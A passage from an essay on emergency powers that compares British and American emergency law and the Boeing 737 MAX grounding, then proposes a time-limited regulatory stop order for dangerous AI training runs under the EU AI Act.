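When even a well-run consultation would take too long, standing emergency powers let a government act first and hear objections afterwards. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations at once, but these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. American law puts more of the burden on those who want to end an emergency, because a president can renew it every year and veto an attempt by Congress to stop it. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was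 still in force 46 years later.

Emergency orders also need a condition for lifting them. In March 2019, three days after a second fatal crash, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. They let it fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the plane's software and the regulators had approved new pilot training. Regulators could ground the plane quickly because a grounded plane can't crash, but they wanted evidence about the cause before letting it return, which took much longer.

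The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power. It can ask a company to restrict or recall a general-purpose model and fine the company if it refuses. This power covers models on the market, so it would probably not stop a dangerous training run. A law that did could follow the British pattern. An order to stop would take effect immediately and expire after 30 days unless the regulator had published its evidence and heard from the company and from outsiders. If the regulator were wrong, the company would lose a month, which is less time than Anthropic gave up voluntarily that winter.
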